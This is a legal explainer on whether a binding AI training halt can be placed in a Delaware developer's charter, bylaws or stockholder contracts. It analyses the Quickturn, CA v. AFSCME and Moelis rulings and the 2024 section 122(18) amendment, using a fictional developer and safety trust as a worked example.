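# Putting a binding AI training halt in a Delaware charter after Moelis and section 122(18)

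## Who can limit a Delaware board, and in which document

The Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) is the statute under which Delaware corporations are formed, and it gives the power to run them to their boards of directors. A binding training halt is a term that legally forbids an AI developer to start or continue specified AI training once a stated condition is met. Such a term takes some of that power away from the board, which Delaware law allows in some documents but not in others. The most important document is the charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that the company files with the state.

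Delaware's rules on boards apply to a developer only if it is a Delaware corporation, and a company's address does not show where it is incorporated. Quickturn, whose takeover fight is discussed below, was a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Jose, California. Under section 103 of the DGCL, the Secretary of State keeps a copy of every filed charter as a permanent public record, so an outsider can find out whether a named developer is a Delaware corporation and whether its charter already limits the board.

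### Directors, stockholders and duties

A board consists of one or more people, called directors, who decide by majority vote. Stockholders, who own the company's shares, elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them. But stockholders have no right to manage the business themselves. Open Casebook stresses this for beginners because many people assume that owners run the company.

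Directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its stockholders ahead of their own. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide, explains that courts defer to the business judgment of directors who meet both duties. The duties never lapse, so a director who comes to believe that a training halt is ruining the company may conclude that they require lifting it.

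### A promise that the same board can withdraw

Example AI is a fictional Delaware developer with five directors. Its board resolves that the company will pause training if its models become too dangerous. Under the default voting rule in section 141(b) of the DGCL, three of the five directors make a quorum, and a majority of those present acts for the board. Two directors could therefore repeal the resolution at a meeting of three. An entirely new board that opposed the resolution could also repeal it.

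In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy is a company document that matches safety measures to the capabilities of its models. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member contrasting the more flexible new system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* relays TIME's report that the chief executive and the board approved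 the change unanimously.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written from inside the company but in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP" and that earlier versions warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, and Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework". The company may be right to want that freedom, but a halt would set it back most under the competition that Kaplan described, and a promise it can drop at that point is of little use to someone who wanted a binding one.

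A board policy may occasionally be enforceable in court. The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) cites a 2005 ruling of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, for the idea that a policy could be enforceable if stockholders relied on it to their detriment when voting. In that case, News Corporation's stockholders had voted to move the company's legal home to Delaware. The exception is narrow because the claimants must have given something up in reliance on the promise. Members of the public who merely felt reassured by a safety policy would have trouble meeting that requirement.

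### The two sentences of section 141(a)

The first sentence of section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* (DGCL) gives the board the power to manage a corporation's "business and affairs" or direct their management, except as "otherwise provided in this chapter or in its certificate of incorporation". "This chapter" is the DGCL, so the exception covers the statute and the charter. It does not mention bylaws, contracts or board resolutions.

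The second sentence of section 141(a) applies when the charter takes a power from the directors. Whoever the charter names then exercises the "powers and duties" that the DGCL would have left with the board, but only to the extent the charter provides. Because the sentence covers duties as well as powers, an outside body that receives a board power may also take on the matching obligations. Section 102(b)(7) fits that reading. It lets a charter shield directors from some claims for money damages, and it extends the word "director" to anyone who exercises board powers under such a charter term. The legislature evidently expected that people outside the board would sometimes hold those powers.

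Section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to contain any term "for the management of the business", and any term "creating, defining, limiting and regulating the powers" of the corporation, its directors and its stockholders. The word "limiting" is the useful one for a training halt. Such terms must not be "contrary to the laws of this State", and how much that condition rules out has been disputed.

### Example AI's halt

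The founders of Example AI want something sturdier than a board resolution. They set up the safety trust, an independent body (also fictional) that will hold rights over the halt, and they propose one sentence for the charter:

> The Corporation shall not start or continue any training run of more than 10^26 operations while the Safety Trust has in effect a written notice that the Corporation's safeguards are inadequate.

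An operation is a single arithmetic step that a chip performs, so the number measures the size of a training run. The founders picked that number for illustration.

This halt depends on whether the trust sends a notice, which is a fact outside the charter. Section 102(d) allows most charter terms to depend on "facts ascertainable outside such instrument", and the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* counts "a determination or action by any person or body" among such facts. The charter must state clearly and explicitly how the outside fact operates on the term. Example AI's sentence does this reasonably well, since it bars large training runs while the notice stands. It is much less clear about when the trust may send a notice, because it gives no test for "inadequate", and a lawyer for the company would challenge that word first.

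It is less obvious whose power the sentence affects. On one reading, the corporation temporarily loses a power and nobody else gains it. On another, the trust now makes a decision that used to belong to the directors, so the second sentence of section 141(a) applies and the trust may owe duties to Example AI's stockholders. The founders would want to know which reading is correct before asking anyone to serve as a trustee.

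### The order of the documents

Five kinds of document could hold the same sentence. They differ in who can change them and in what overrides them.

| Document | Who can change it | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (the DGCL) | The Delaware legislature | Constitutional and federal law |
| Charter | As a rule, the board and the stockholders together | The statute |
| Bylaws | The stockholders, and the board too if the charter gives it that power | The statute and the charter |
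| Contracts | The parties to the contract | The statute and the charter |
| Board policies | The board alone | All of the above |

Bylaws are the company's internal rules on matters such as meetings, notice and voting. They rank below the law and the charter because section 109(b) of the DGCL bars any bylaw "inconsistent with law or with the certificate of incorporation".

Contracts fit less neatly into this order because they are not subordinate to the bylaws in the way that bylaws are subordinate to the charter. A company that breaks a contract may have to pay damages, unlike one that rewrites its own policy. The Moelis litigation concerned whether a contract with stockholders could limit the board. According to Vice Chancellor Laster (2026) in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, the Court of Chancery held in 2024 that many such terms violated section 141(a), and the Delaware Supreme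 Court reversed in January 2026 without deciding that point. Section 122(18) has in any case allowed many of these terms in contracts with stockholders since August 2024. The charter still outranks such contracts because, according to the synopsis of Senate Bill 313, it can deny the corporation the power to make them.

Another advantage of the charter is that it binds more people than a contract, which binds those who signed it. The charter is also contractual, but later stockholders take their stock on the terms already in place, according to Open Casebook. An investor who buys shares in Example AI ten years from now buys them subject to the halt, if the halt is still in the charter.

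### A rights plan: Quickturn v. Shapiro

In August 1998 Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company, made a hostile offer for Quickturn at $12.125 a share, about 50% above the market price, and announced that it would try to replace Quickturn's eight directors. Quickturn already had a rights plan, or "poison pill". Once a bidder's stake passes a set level, such a plan lets every other stockholder buy new shares cheaply. This makes the takeover prohibitively expensive unless the board first cancels, or "redeems", the rights.

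Mentor tried to get around the plan by electing directors who would redeem it. Quickturn's board responded by adding a clause that applied if stockholders elected a new majority. It barred the new board from redeeming the rights for six months if doing so would help a bidder who had nominated or financed the new directors. The sitting directors were in effect limiting their successors' power.

The Court of Chancery struck the clause down as a disproportionate response to the bid. In *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed on a different ground, which bears directly on a training halt. It read section 141(a) as requiring any limit on the board's authority to appear in the charter, and Quickturn's charter contained none. The clause limited only one power and expired after six months, but the court still held it invalid because that power concerned the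 possible sale of the company, "an area of fundamental importance to the shareholders". The court also objected that the clause could have stopped the new directors from redeeming the rights even when their fiduciary duties required it.

Suppose Example AI's directors declare their pause resolution irrevocable for five years. The resolution would last ten times as long as the clause in Quickturn, and it would restrict an AI developer's main business. I doubt a defender could save it by arguing that the court was thinking about takeovers and that training is an operational matter. The court stated its reading of section 141(a) in general terms, and its objection to restricting a newly elected board applies to training as readily as to a sale.

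### A bylaw: CA v. AFSCME

The directors adopted the clause in Quickturn. Ten years later the same court considered a limit proposed by a stockholder. The AFSCME Employees Pension Plan, a union-linked fund that held stock in CA, Inc., proposed a bylaw under which the board "shall cause" the company to repay the reasonable campaign expenses of stockholders who ran candidates for fewer than half of the board's seats and won at least one. CA wanted to leave the proposal off the ballot. Each side sent the federal securities regulator, the SEC, an opinion from Delaware lawyers. The opinions contradicted each other, so the SEC put two questions to the Delaware Supreme Court.

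The first question was whether stockholders could adopt such a bylaw. CA argued that section 102(b)(1) reserves every limit on directors for the charter. Justice Jacobs (2008), writing for the court in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan*, rejected this because nearly every bylaw limits the board somehow, so CA's argument would leave stockholders with no bylaws to write. He wrote that bylaws properly define the process by which a board decides and do not dictate "specific substantive business decisions". The court declined to fix an exact boundary, but it found the repayment bylaw a proper subject for stockholder action because it concerned elections.

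The bylaw failed on the second question, whether it would break Delaware law, because it obliged the board to pay even where fiduciary duty might forbid payment, and it had no clause reserving the directors' full power to act on their duties. Fiduciary duty might forbid payment if, for instance, a competitor's allies had won seats to extract the company's secrets. AFSCME replied that the bylaw took the decision away from the directors and so relieved them of any duty over it, but Jacobs called that argument "more semantical than substantive".

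If Example AI's stockholders adopted the halt as a bylaw, it would probably fail for two reasons. "Shall not start or continue any training run" dictates a business decision rather than an election or meeting procedure, and the bylaw has no clause letting directors override the halt whenever they judge that their duties require it. That clause would be easy to add, but the halt would then be little stronger than a board policy, although a court could at least review the directors' judgment. A procedural bylaw is more likely to survive. Jacobs cited with approval an earlier case in which the court upheld a stockholder bylaw requiring unanimous board approval for any board action, so a bylaw requiring a unanimous vote before each large training run might well be valid. It would slow training down, but it would not prevent any run that all five directors approved.

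Jacobs added in a footnote that it made no legal difference whether stockholders or directors had imposed the limit, unless the limit took the form of a charter amendment. He ended the opinion by saying that the bylaw's supporters could seek to amend the charter or ask the legislature to change the law. When the legislature changed the law on stockholder contracts in 2024, it did not change the outcome of either case because, according to the synopsis of Senate Bill 313, neither company had received anything in exchange for the limit on its board.

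## What the Moelis courts decided

A sitting board wrote the clause in Quickturn, and a stockholder proposed the bylaw in CA v. AFSCME. Moelis & Company, an investment bank incorporated in Delaware, limited its board by signing a contract with its founder. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery issued two opinions in the lawsuit over that contract, one on whether the suit was filed too late and one on whether the contract was lawful. The Delaware Supreme Court's January 2026 decision addressed only the first question.

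### The founder's agreement

Kenneth Moelis founded the bank in 2007 and took it public in 2014. The Supreme Court's opinion, *Moelis & Company v. West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (Traynor, 2026), explains how he kept control. Public investors bought Class A shares with one vote each. Partner Holdings, a partnership he controlled, received Class B shares with ten votes each, which gave him about 96.8% of the votes. The extra votes lasted only while he met five conditions in the charter, such as being alive and owning at least 5% of the Class A stock.

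On 15 April 2014, the day before the Class A shares began trading, the company signed a stockholder agreement with Partner Holdings. It contained 18 pre-approval requirements, each barring the board from taking a listed action without Partner Holdings' prior consent. These left the board little to manage on its own. It needed consent to borrow more than $20 million, issue preferred stock, adopt a rights plan, amend the charter or bylaws, merge the company, appoint or remove officers, pay dividends or adopt an annual budget.

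The agreement also let Partner Holdings name candidates for a majority of the board's seats. The board had to recommend those candidates to stockholders, try to keep itself to 11 seats, replace any departing designee with another, and give the designees a proportionate share of committee places.

These rights added little while Kenneth Moelis held nearly all the votes, because he could have replaced any director who defied him. They mattered more once his voting power fell below 50%, since the agreement did not require him to hold a majority. From April 2021, Partner Holdings gave up some of these rights to comply with stock exchange rules. It named only two candidates for the board, which now has five members, and waived its committee places.

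The West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund bought Class A shares in November 2014 and sued in March 2023. It brought a facial challenge, which attacks a term as written, rather than an as-applied challenge, which attacks a particular use of the term. The fund asked the court to declare that the challenged terms violated section 141(a). The company replied that the suit was too late, because the 2014 prospectus had disclosed the agreement, and too early, because the fund should wait until somebody used the agreement to breach a fiduciary duty. Laster (2024) rejected both defences on 12 February 2024 in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* and issued the merits opinion 11 days later.

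### Governance agreements and commercial agreements

Section 141(a) cannot sensibly apply to every contract that narrows a board's choices, because nearly every contract does. For example, a bank may lend on condition that the borrower takes on no more debt, and a buyer may reserve a factory's output for years ahead. In the merits opinion, *Opinion Addressing the Validity of Provisions in a Stockholder Agreement*, Laster (2024) therefore first asked whether the contract was an internal governance arrangement, which must satisfy section 141(a), or an external commercial agreement, which need not.

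He used several signs to tell them apart. The Moelis terms regulated the company's internal affairs, and according to Kilpatrick's *Changes to Stockholder Consent Rights after Moelis Decision*, a law firm's note, he thought they looked like terms that would normally appear in a charter or in the rights of preferred stock. Preferred stock is a class of shares with special rights that the company sets when it creates the class. Another law firm's note, Cadwalader's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, lists further signs:

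- whether a commercial exchange underlies the contract
- whether the wronged party would ask for damages or for an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something
- how long the contract lasts and whether the corporation can end it

A loan usually falls on the commercial side. The lender has put up money, the limits on the borrower help the lender recover it, and the contract ends when the borrower repays. According to a law-firm note on Publicnow, Laster's distinction is that section 141(a) applies where "governance is the point" but not where governance rights "protect the [commercial] bargain".

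The Moelis agreement was an easy case on this test. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Court of Chancery Imposes Limits on Internal Governance Arrangements* quotes the opinion's description of its terms as "prototypical governance provisions in a prototypical governance agreement". The note on Publicnow predicted that other contracts would be harder to classify because many mix governance and commercial terms, and it pointed out that Laster had not decided how to treat one common type, the activist settlement. In these settlements, a company typically gives board seats to a dissident investor, who in return calls off a public campaign against it. The company gets something of value, but much of what it gives up is influence over the board.

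### The Abercrombie test

A governance arrangement is not automatically invalid. In the merits opinion, the court next applied the test from Abercrombie v. Davies, a 1956 Court of Chancery ruling that struck down a governance arrangement made six years earlier. According to Klehr Harrison, a term fails that test if it largely relieves directors of the duty to use their own best judgment on management questions, or if it limits "in a substantial way" their freedom to decide management policy.

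The word "substantial" allows minor limits, but 18 vetoes over the company's main decisions were not minor. Justia's case summary, *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, reports the finding that the invalid terms effectively transferred management of the corporation to Kenneth Moelis. Several terms on board seats survived.

| Term in the agreement | Result in the merits opinion |
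|---|---|
| Partner Holdings must approve 18 kinds of board action | Invalid |
| The board must recommend Partner Holdings' candidates to stockholders | Invalid |
| The board must fill a departing designee's seat with another designee | Invalid |
| The board must keep to a maximum size | Invalid |
| Designees get a proportionate share of committee places | Invalid |
| Partner Holdings may designate a number of candidates | Not invalid on its face |
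| The company must nominate those candidates | Not invalid on its face |
| The company must make reasonable efforts to get them elected and keep them in office | Not invalid on its face |

The surviving terms mainly secured Partner Holdings' candidates a place on the ballot, and stockholders could still vote against them. Most of the invalid terms dictated decisions that section 141(a) leaves to the directors, such as whom to recommend or appoint. Kilpatrick notes that the committee term prevented the board from setting up an independent committee without Kenneth Moelis's consent, although boards often want such a committee when a founder has a personal interest in a deal. Laster also held that this term violated section 141(c), which lets the board create and staff its own committees.

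The terms that survived may not hold up in every situation. As Traynor noted, a claimant bringing a facial challenge must show that a term cannot operate lawfully "under any circumstances". A term that survives a facial challenge can still face an as-applied challenge when somebody misuses it.

Laster objected mostly to the choice of document. According to Traynor, Laster accepted that Kenneth Moelis could have got "the vast majority of what he wanted" by putting it in the charter. Laster also suggested using preferred stock. The company's charter gave its board "blank check" authority to create a class of preferred stock and set its rights, so the company could have issued stock with special voting rights and the right to appoint directors. The certificate of designations, which sets out those rights, becomes part of the charter under section 104 of the DGCL, so it meets the requirement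 that limits on the board appear in the charter.

Laster qualified this in a footnote, writing that Kenneth Moelis might not get everything he wanted because even a charter term "cannot override a mandatory feature of the DGCL". He speculated about which limits on a board might be invalid even in a charter, but he did not say that any of the Moelis terms would be, and he left those issues "for another day".

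### Example AI's halt in a contract

Suppose Example AI sells the safety trust 100 shares and puts the one-sentence halt in a stockholder agreement instead of its charter. The halt bars large training runs while the trust's notice is in effect. Section 122(18) now protects many contracts like this agreement, but under the merits opinion alone the agreement would probably fail.

The agreement would count as a governance arrangement by every sign. The sentence imposing the halt restricts what Example AI's directors may decide, and the founders originally drafted it for a charter. The trust pays for its shares, but the halt does little to protect such a small investment. A forbidden training run would cost the trust almost no money, so the trust would ask for an injunction rather than damages. The agreement has no end date, and Example AI has no right to cancel it.

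The company has more arguments under the Abercrombie test. The halt covers one subject, whereas the Moelis requirements covered 18. Example AI's directors could still release existing models, start smaller training runs, raise money and choose officers. The halt also has no effect until the trust sends a notice.

These points probably do not save the halt. Large training runs are central to what a developer of advanced models does, and once the notice is in effect, five directors who all believe the safeguards are excellent still cannot start one. The clause in Quickturn restricted a single power for six months, and the Delaware Supreme Court struck it down. It does not help much that the halt has no effect at first, because the Moelis requirements also had no effect until the board wanted to do something on the list. A milder term, such as requiring Example AI to consult the trust and wait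 30 days before a large run, would have a better chance because the directors would still make the final decision.

The same sentence could instead appear in a three-year contract under which a cloud company rents chips to Example AI. That contract would have an obvious commercial purpose and a known end date, and either side would normally claim money if the other broke it. Cadwalader notes that Laster distinguished supply and credit agreements from the Moelis agreement. If a court agreed that the contract was commercial, section 141(a) would not apply, and the court would not need to ask how much the halt restricted the directors.

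However, the clause forbids "any training run", including runs on chips that Example AI owns or rents from somebody else. The cloud company loses nothing when its customer trains on other machines, so its damages would be close to zero, and it would struggle to explain how the clause protects the rental bargain. An opponent could plausibly argue that the clause's real purpose is governance and that the parties had attached a board constraint to a chip rental.

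The cloud company could limit the clause to runs on its own machines, which it has good reasons to control, such as its reputation and possible legal liability. That limit would make the contract version of the halt easiest to defend but also easiest to avoid, because Example AI could move the run to another supplier. The contract version also relies on a supplier that earns money from training to enforce a ban on training, and the two companies could agree to drop the clause without asking the trust.

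### The appeal: void and voidable terms

The company appealed. Its best argument was that the challenger had waited too long, but it could use that argument only if the disputed terms were voidable rather than void. A void term has no legal effect from the start, and neither ratification nor a defence such as delay can save it. A voidable term has effect until a court sets it aside, so the company can ratify it or argue delay. Laster had reasoned that terms that violate section 141(a) are void, so the delay of nearly nine years made no difference.

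All five justices disagreed. Traynor wrote that a court should ask whether the corporation had any lawful way to do what the parties agreed to. The term is void only if no lawful way exists. If one does and the corporation chose the wrong method, the term is at most voidable.

He illustrated the difference with earlier cases. In Nevins v. Bryan (2005), an organisation took several actions at a meeting for which it had given faulty notice. The actions were voidable because the organisation could have taken them lawfully with proper notice. In PHL Variable v. Price Dawe (2011), strangers had started a life insurance policy without any insurable interest in the insured person's life. The court held the policy void as a wager on a human life, and better paperwork would not have made it valid.

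In August 2025 the Supreme Court asked the parties for extra briefs on which of the Moelis terms the corporation had the power to adopt by some permitted method, because they had said little about the question. The company answered that it could have put all of them in its charter. The fund described ways the terms might work unfairly, but it did not meet its burden of proof because it named no mandatory rule of Delaware law that would have kept them out. The court concluded that if the terms conflicted with section 141(a) at all, they were voidable.

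The ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants to put a training halt in a charter, though less so than it first appears. The court held that the fund had not shown that any of the Moelis terms would be invalid in a charter, but it did not hold that each term would be valid there. In his 2026 opinion in Dollens, Laster describes the ruling a little more strongly, as reasoning that charter terms could have validly achieved everything the Moelis terms did. A future opponent of a charter halt would probably insist on the narrower reading and make the arguments about mandatory law that the fund did not make.

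Laster named the new approach "the doctrine of hypothetical legal significance" because it doesn't require anyone to have used the lawful method. He welcomed it even though it reversed his ruling. A void act can undermine later acts that depend on it, and he had argued in an earlier case against adding to the list of void acts.

The approach weakens a protection for investors. In Quickturn, the Delaware Supreme Court read section 141(a) as requiring limits on the board to appear in the charter, where every investor can find them. A contract that unlawfully imposes a limit the charter could have contained is now only voidable, so it may become secure against a facial challenge if nobody sues in time.

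### Three years to sue

Laches is the defence that a claimant waited unreasonably long to sue. Traynor restated its three elements: the claimant knew of the claim, the claimant delayed unreasonably, and the delay unfairly disadvantaged the defendant (prejudice). To judge the delay, Delaware courts usually borrow the time limit for a comparable legal claim, which in this case was three years. They presume that a suit filed after that limit is unreasonably late, although unusual circumstances can change that.

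The fund's suit was therefore late if the three years began in 2014. Laster had held that they did not, because he saw the agreement as a wrong that continued for as long as the board operated under it. He worried that otherwise a company could write into its charter that stockholders would elect directors only every five years, contrary to the DGCL, and nobody could attack the term on its face after three years. The same would be true of a founder's contract that made the elected board "purely advisory". He added that lawyers who bring stockholder suits might not notice in time, because they concentrate on larger companies and on legal theories that have worked before.

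Traynor held that the claim arose when the company signed the agreement in April 2014. The signing was the only wrongful act the fund alleged, and a court could have granted complete relief immediately. The later limits on the board were effects of the signing and did not restart the limitations period. He relied partly on Kahn v. Seaboard, a 1993 case about a ten-year shipping contract signed in 1986. A stockholder sued in 1990 and called the company's payments under the contract a continuing wrong. The court said that any wrong had happened when the company took on the obligations.

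The courts also disagreed about prejudice. Laster found none, because the parties agreed on the facts and no evidence had been lost. Traynor answered that a court presumes prejudice once the analogous limitations period has passed, and that the fund had offered no excuse for its delay. The prospectus had described the agreement before the fund bought its shares.

The Supreme Court's test for voidness seems to resolve part of Laster's worry. Another of his examples was a charter term that stops stockholders from inspecting the company's books. Delaware courts have held that even a charter cannot remove that right, so the term would presumably be void, and a stockholder could challenge it even after 20 years. The founder with an advisory board is a harder case. Section 141(a) lets a charter give board powers to someone else, so a court might call the contract voidable and reject a late challenge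 to it. Traynor answered the general concern by saying that stockholders have three years to bring a facial challenge, that courts can extend the period in unusual cases, and that as-applied challenges remain available afterwards.

Suppose Example AI signs a halt agreement in October 2026, tells its stockholders, and later learns that the agreement conflicts with section 141(a) and that no statute saves it. If the charter could have contained the same halt, a stockholder who challenges the agreement's wording after October 2029 would presumably be too late. Disclosure matters because laches requires that the claimant knew or should have known about the claim. An agreement that a private company kept secret might stay open to challenge for longer.

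The passage of time protects the halt less once the trust first uses it. If the trust sends a notice in 2031 and stops a large training run, a stockholder could bring an as-applied challenge to that use. The suit would come when the halt mattered most, and the years in which the halt went unused would not bar it.

### What remains of the merits opinion

The Supreme Court gave no view on whether the Moelis terms violated section 141(a). Traynor said this in a footnote, adding that the court had not considered section 122(18) because the legislature had excluded pending lawsuits from it. The court reversed the judgment in the opinion of 12 February 2024 and vacated the order of 4 March 2024 that put both Chancery opinions into effect. It also vacated a $6 million legal fee award to the fund. The fee had rewarded the fund for supposedly improving the company's governance, and the ruling undid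 that benefit.

Published summaries differ on whether the Supreme Court reversed the merits opinion. DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) treats both Chancery opinions as reversed. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) says that the legislature had already limited the ruling to old disputes and that the appeal "eliminated its application altogether". Business Law Today's *Current Month (January 2026)* (2026) reports that the court reversed the timing opinion and did not address the holding on section 141(a). This best fits the Supreme Court's wording, which does not list the merits opinion itself among what it reversed and vacated. In June 2026 Laster marked the timing opinion as reversed when citing it, but not the merits opinion.

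The merits opinion therefore no longer binds Moelis & Company, and its statement that the terms were void is wrong under the Supreme Court's test. The opinion now stands only as one trial judge's reasoning about which contracts section 141(a) covers and how much restriction it allows. Other judges may follow that reasoning but do not have to, and the Supreme Court could reject it in a later case.

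Because of section 122(18), the merits opinion hardly matters any more for most stockholder agreements. But that section covers only contracts with current or prospective stockholders. If the safety trust neither owned shares in Example AI nor planned to buy any, its contract would fall outside the section, and an opponent would likely start with the merits opinion. The same is true of the cloud company's rental contract, unless the cloud company is also an investor.

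### Wagner v. BRP

In Wagner v. BRP Group, also decided in 2024, the Court of Chancery again found that similar pre-approval requirements violated section 141(a). According to Laster, Wagner and Seavitt v. N-Able went further than Moelis by holding that particular requirements also violated other sections of the DGCL, including those on officers, charter amendments and mergers.

Those extra holdings could matter to Example AI if its founders also wanted the safety trust to approve charter amendments and mergers, so that nobody could use either one to remove the halt. A challenger could then rely on more of the statute than section 141(a). Under the Moelis appeal, the challenger could prove the consent rights void only by showing that no lawful method, including a charter term, could have created them.

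The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Wagner ruling on 7 May 2026 and sent the case back, so the Chancery opinion is a weaker authority than the Moelis merits opinion. After the Moelis appeal, a company in another pending case could argue that terms like these had only ever been voidable, so a complaint calling them void had never had merit and could not support a settlement. According to Laster, the Supreme Court rejected that argument in Wagner, acknowledging that the Moelis appeal had changed the law on voidness and holding that the Wagner complaint had merit when the stockholder filed it.

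This is a little hard to reconcile with the Moelis appeal, in which Traynor had presented Laster's rule as inconsistent with the court's precedent. If the precedents had been that clear, the law would not have needed to change. The later account is fairer to stockholders who sued while the Court of Chancery was ruling in their favour.

The ruling also affects who is likely to challenge a board constraint. The Moelis award shows how much a successful challenge could once earn, at least until an appeal. Stockholders who sued before January 2026 can cite Wagner when they defend a settlement. Someone who now attacks an old halt agreement at Example AI can't rely on Wagner in the same way, because the test for voidness is already known. A lawyer considering that case would have to find a mandatory rule that the halt breaks, or a recent use of the halt to challenge.

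## What section 122(18) allows a contract with stockholders to do

The Delaware legislature responded to the merits opinion within five months. Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024, lets a corporation give stockholders by contract many of the controls over the board that Laster had said belonged in the charter. The rest of section 122 lists ordinary corporate powers, such as suing, lending money and paying pensions. Zeberkiewicz (2024), a Delaware lawyer whose firm helped draft the amendments, explains in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* that the legislature added the new paragraph to this list to ensure that corporations had the power to make governance agreements.

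Section 122(18), added by the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, opens with the words "Notwithstanding § 141(a)", so a contract that qualifies can limit the board without any support in the charter. A contract qualifies only if the corporation makes it with a stockholder and gets something in return. Even then, a term is unenforceable against the corporation if it conflicts with the charter or could not lawfully appear in one.

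### Who can sign, and in exchange for what

The other party must be a current or prospective stockholder or a beneficial owner of stock. A beneficial owner is someone whose shares are held in another name, such as a customer whose broker holds the shares. The text sets no minimum shareholding or period of ownership, and it does not define "prospective". An investor who signs the agreement together with a contract to buy shares clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether someone who merely might buy shares one day does.

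The stockholder must also make the contract "in its or their capacity as such", and people often deal with a company in more than one capacity. Joe Kiani founded Masimo Corporation in 1989 and ran it until September 2024. His 2015 employment agreement promised him a "special payment" of 2.7 million share units and $35 million, on top of severance, if he left for certain reasons, including losing the chair of the board. An activist hedge fund won two board seats in 2023 and two more in 2024, and the second vote removed Kiani from the board. He resigned, claimed the payment and sued in California, where the agreement required the parties to litigate. Masimo sued in Delaware to invalidate the agreement, arguing that section 122(18) was irrelevant because Kiani had signed as an employee.

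In *Masimo Corporation v. Kiani*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) rejected that argument and dismissed the Delaware suit. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) summarises the ruling as covering agreements that a stockholder makes at least partly in that capacity. According to Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Enforces Non-Delaware Choice of Forum in Corporate Governance Contract*, Kiani met this test because he was also acting as the controlling stockholder when he made the contract.

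The corporation must receive consideration, which is whatever one party gives in exchange for the other's promise. The board sets the minimum consideration, which can consist of persuading a stockholder to act or refrain from acting. Under Zeberkiewicz's lenient reading, the directors need not name a figure as long as they approve an agreement that clearly gives the corporation something. The condition mainly distinguishes bargains from arrangements such as rights plans and stockholder bylaws.

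According to the Delaware General Assembly's official synopsis of the bill, the consideration has to go to the corporation itself. If the safety trust bought its shares from one of Example AI's founders, the company would receive nothing from the sale. The trust could solve this by promising the company something in the agreement, such as a review of its safeguards every six months at the trust's expense.

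### Three ways to word the halt

Section 122(18) lists three kinds of term that a corporation may agree to, without excluding others. The corporation may restrict or prohibit its own actions, require someone's consent before it acts, or promise that it or someone else will act or refrain from acting. Example AI's halt can take any of these forms. If it is written as a prohibition, the contract can reuse the founders' charter sentence almost word for word, with Example AI agreeing not to start or continue a large run while the trust's notice is in effect.

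As a consent requirement, it no longer depends on a notice:

> The Company shall not start any training run of more than 10^26 operations without the prior written consent of the Safety Trust.

As a promise to act, it tells the company what to do and by when:

> Within 48 hours after the Safety Trust sends a written notice that the Company's safeguards are inadequate, the Company shall stop every training run of more than 10^26 operations, and its board of directors shall meet to review the safeguards. The Company shall not resume any such run until the Safety Trust withdraws the notice.

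The prohibition and the consent requirement differ most when the trust does nothing. Under the prohibition, Example AI may train until it receives a notice, so training continues if the trust runs out of money or its trustees cannot agree. Under the consent requirement, the same inaction blocks every large run. Example AI's investors would probably ask for a clause that treats 60 days of silence as consent, which would make the requirement much more like the prohibition because the trust would again have to act to stop a run.

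The consent requirement also leaves a gap because it covers only the start of a training run, and a model may first show dangerous abilities partway through. The promise to act covers that case, and its deadline gives a court a definite term to apply.

The contract can require the consent of someone other than the stockholder who signed it. The statute refers to "one or more persons or bodies", which may include directors and stockholders but need not. Alphonso, a startup that sells technology for advertising on smart televisions, gave directors this role in 2020, when LG Electronics bought control of it through a subsidiary. Cook (2026), in *Mayya v. Lee*, describes the agreement as requiring approval from at least one director chosen by a group of founders and other minority holders for any deal between Alphonso and that subsidiary. Zeberkiewicz expects carefully drafted terms of this kind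 to survive a facial challenge.

Example AI could also require the consent of a director the trust nominates. That director would see the company's internal information, which an outside trust might struggle to get. But the director would owe fiduciary duties to Example AI and all its stockholders, and might feel obliged to approve a profitable training run that the trust would have refused.

Zeberkiewicz points out that a charter can give a stockholder the power to carry out a corporate action alone, whereas any such contract may still need the board or somebody else to act. This makes little difference to a training run that has not started, because Example AI complies by doing nothing. But somebody at the company has to stop a run already under way. If nobody does, the contract gives the trust a claim for breach but no authority to shut down the machines.

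A promise also cannot replace a vote that the DGCL requires. Suppose Example AI promises the trust that it will put the halt in its charter within a year. According to the synopsis, the company would still need every approval the statute requires for the amendment. If the stockholders voted it down, a court could not order the company to keep the promise, although the trust might claim damages.

### The proviso

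Under the section 122(18) proviso, a court first asks whether a contract term conflicts with the company's existing charter, and then whether the term would conflict with Delaware law if it appeared in the charter. The term is unenforceable against the corporation to the extent of either conflict.

The legislature also provided that a restriction does not conflict with the DGCL or the charter merely because some provision "authorizes or empowers" the board to take the restricted action. Without that rule, the proviso could defeat nearly every contract that the section allows. The DGCL gives the board power over the company's business, and many charters repeat that grant, so an opponent could argue that any limit on the board conflicts with both.

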